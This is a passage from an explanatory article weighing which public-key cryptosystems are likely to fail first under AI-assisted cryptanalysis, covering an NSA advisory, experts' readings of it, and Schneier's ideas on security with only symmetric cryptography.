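| Factoring | 1977 | Largest total, when combined with finite-field discrete logarithms |
| Syndrome decoding | 1978 | Named in July as an area with particularly few analysts |
| ECDLP | 1985 | Less than lattices |
| Lattices | 1996 | About 1.7 times ECDLP |

Code-based cryptography, in contrast to lattices, is older than elliptic-curve cryptography, yet Green described it in July as a novel area that too few people had analysed. Schneier's 2018 essay lists it among the tools from the late 1970s and early 1980s that the world might have to return to. Judging by age would therefore mean trusting codes more than elliptic curves, whereas Green's July assessment would be a reason to be wary of them.

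Years of study probably provide evidence of security that volume of work alone does not. Many people working at once will exhaust the ideas the field already has, but outsiders need time to supply the ones it lacks, whether through a new theorem, a new kind of computer or students with different training. In the example of the research teams, a thousand failures left a 33% chance that an attack existed, nearly all of it from attacks that needed a missing idea. If each decade has a 30% chance of supplying that idea, and somebody then uses it, four decades without an attack lower the 33% to 11%, while two decades lower it only to 20%. Elliptic-curve cryptography is roughly four decades old and learning with errors roughly two, so Schneier's ranking makes sense on these assumptions even if lattices have had more work.

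AI could weaken this argument for valuing age. If Marlinspike is right that models connect distant specialties, they may bring to cryptography in a year some ideas that would otherwise have taken decades to arrive. A forty-year-old system would then have less of an advantage over a twenty-year-old one.

The volume of lattice research may overstate the effort that bears on ML-KEM, because researchers have spread their work over several problems. Suppose half of the work applies to every lattice scheme and the other half divides equally among three versions, only one of which matters for ML-KEM. Then about 1.13 of the 1.7 units of lattice effort would bear on ML-KEM, against 1.0 for elliptic curves. This split is invented, but the lattice lead in Green's count is small enough that a plausible split could remove most of it.

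Mathematical structure doesn't settle the order either. Cook sees plenty of it in RSA, elliptic curves and lattices, and knows of no reason why lattices should be immune to new discoveries. Structure does suggest an order within the lattice family, since Martin reports that Anthropic's quantum attack brought no improvement against simpler, less structured lattices.

### Reading the NSA's list

On 2 December, the NSA urged an immediate move to post-quantum algorithms. This surprised Schneier, who argued the next day that newer algorithms have been studied less, so they are more vulnerable to AI and "not safer alternatives". He concluded that the agency must know of something wrong with elliptic curves.

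Valsorda had reached that conclusion on the day of the advisory. The NSA told operators to record any algorithms it hadn't approved. Its examples included elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, EdDSA (a signature scheme that usually relies on a 256-bit curve), and pairing-based systems, which mostly use groups of about that size. RSA was not among the examples. Valsorda inferred that 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. For signatures that can't move to ML-DSA yet, he recommended P-384 or 3,072-bit RSA, and failing those, 2,048-bit RSA, which by the usual estimates is 16 bits weaker than P-256.

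Hurst, who says he trusts Valsorda's judgement, was less sure that the list pointed to an attack. The NSA had already chosen P-384 and RSA keys of 3,072 bits or more in older guidance, so he would have expected to see them again with or without an attack. He thought no one could tell from the public wording which of them was right.

Hurst's objection is good, but Valsorda had other evidence. The NSA had gone against its previous advice by accepting a widely available key exchange that combines ML-KEM with Curve25519, a 256-bit curve. That suggests the agency was in a hurry and trusted ML-KEM to protect the combination even if the curve failed. It doesn't show which older algorithm was at risk. Schneier's source and the people who spoke to the *New York Times* later supported Valsorda's reading, though all are anonymous.

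If they are right, elliptic curves showed a serious weakness before lattices did, the reverse of Schneier's order. This is only mild evidence against ranking by age. Suppose his ranking gave curves a 40% chance of weakening first, while a risk inversely proportional to Green's effort figures gave them 63%. Someone who thought the two views equally likely beforehand should now give the effort-based view a 61% probability. Even that may be too high, because the researchers had reportedly applied their models to cryptography in current use, and elliptic curves are used almost everywhere.

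When Schneier heard that OpenAI was telling its researchers to stop working on cryptography, he predicted that this would help for only a few months, until open models caught up. Goldwasser supports disclosing discoveries carefully but opposes slowing the research, because adversaries can make the same discoveries.

### Security without public-key cryptography

In his 2018 essay on the threat from quantum computers, Schneier considered what would happen if every public-key scheme failed. He expected "a huge blow to security" but believed that people could adapt as long as symmetric ciphers survived. He repeated long passages of the essay on 30 November because he thought the point still stood.

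Strangers would need a third party to give them a shared key. If every pair among 1,000 users had its own secret key, they would need 499,500 keys. Kerberos, a 1980s system, avoids this with a central server that shares a separate key with each user. When two users want to communicate, the server creates a fresh key and sends it to them protected by the keys they already have. GSM mobile networks work on a similar principle, so symmetric cryptography can do this for enormous numbers of people.

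The drawback is that whoever controls the server can read everything. Schneier suggests getting a piece of the key from each of five servers. If an attacker has an independent 10% chance of compromising any one server, the chance of compromising all five is one in 100,000. But users then need all five servers to be working, and if each is available 99% of the time, they will fail to get a key about 5% of the time. Requiring any three of the five pieces would almost eliminate those failures, but it would raise the attacker's chance to just under 1%.

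He also mentions registering in person, perhaps at the shop where someone buys a phone, and using one device to help set up a key on another. But forward secrecy, which keeps old messages safe if an attacker later steals a long-term key, would be "blunted and far more complex".

Digital signatures would probably survive, because Ralph Merkle's signature method from the 1970s needs only a good hash function. Schneier includes it among the tools that would remain. Green alluded to this possibility in July when he mentioned Minicrypt, computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo's name for a hypothetical world where shared-key encryption and digital signatures work but public-key encryption is impossible. In that world, a phone could still check that an update came from its manufacturer, but a shopper visiting a website for the first time would need an intermediary to set up a private connection.

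The essay's timetable has aged worst. Schneier thought in 2018 that building large quantum computers would take decades, and that post-quantum algorithms would probably remain secure for decades too. "Luckily, we have time," he wrote. An attack that runs on ordinary computers wouldn't come with decades of warning. Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish adopting existing standards until the first half of 2027, and that is a much easier job than rebuilding the web around key servers.

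Schneier found it unimaginable that symmetric cryptography would fail as well. As an example of a stronger design, he proposed a version of AES with a 512-bit key and 128 rounds, about nine times as many as the strongest standard version. If even that failed, people would be left with one-time pads, which combine each message with a random key that is as long as the message and used only once. Nobody can break them by calculation. But to send a gigabyte of video, someone would first have to deliver a gigabyte of random key by some other safe route.
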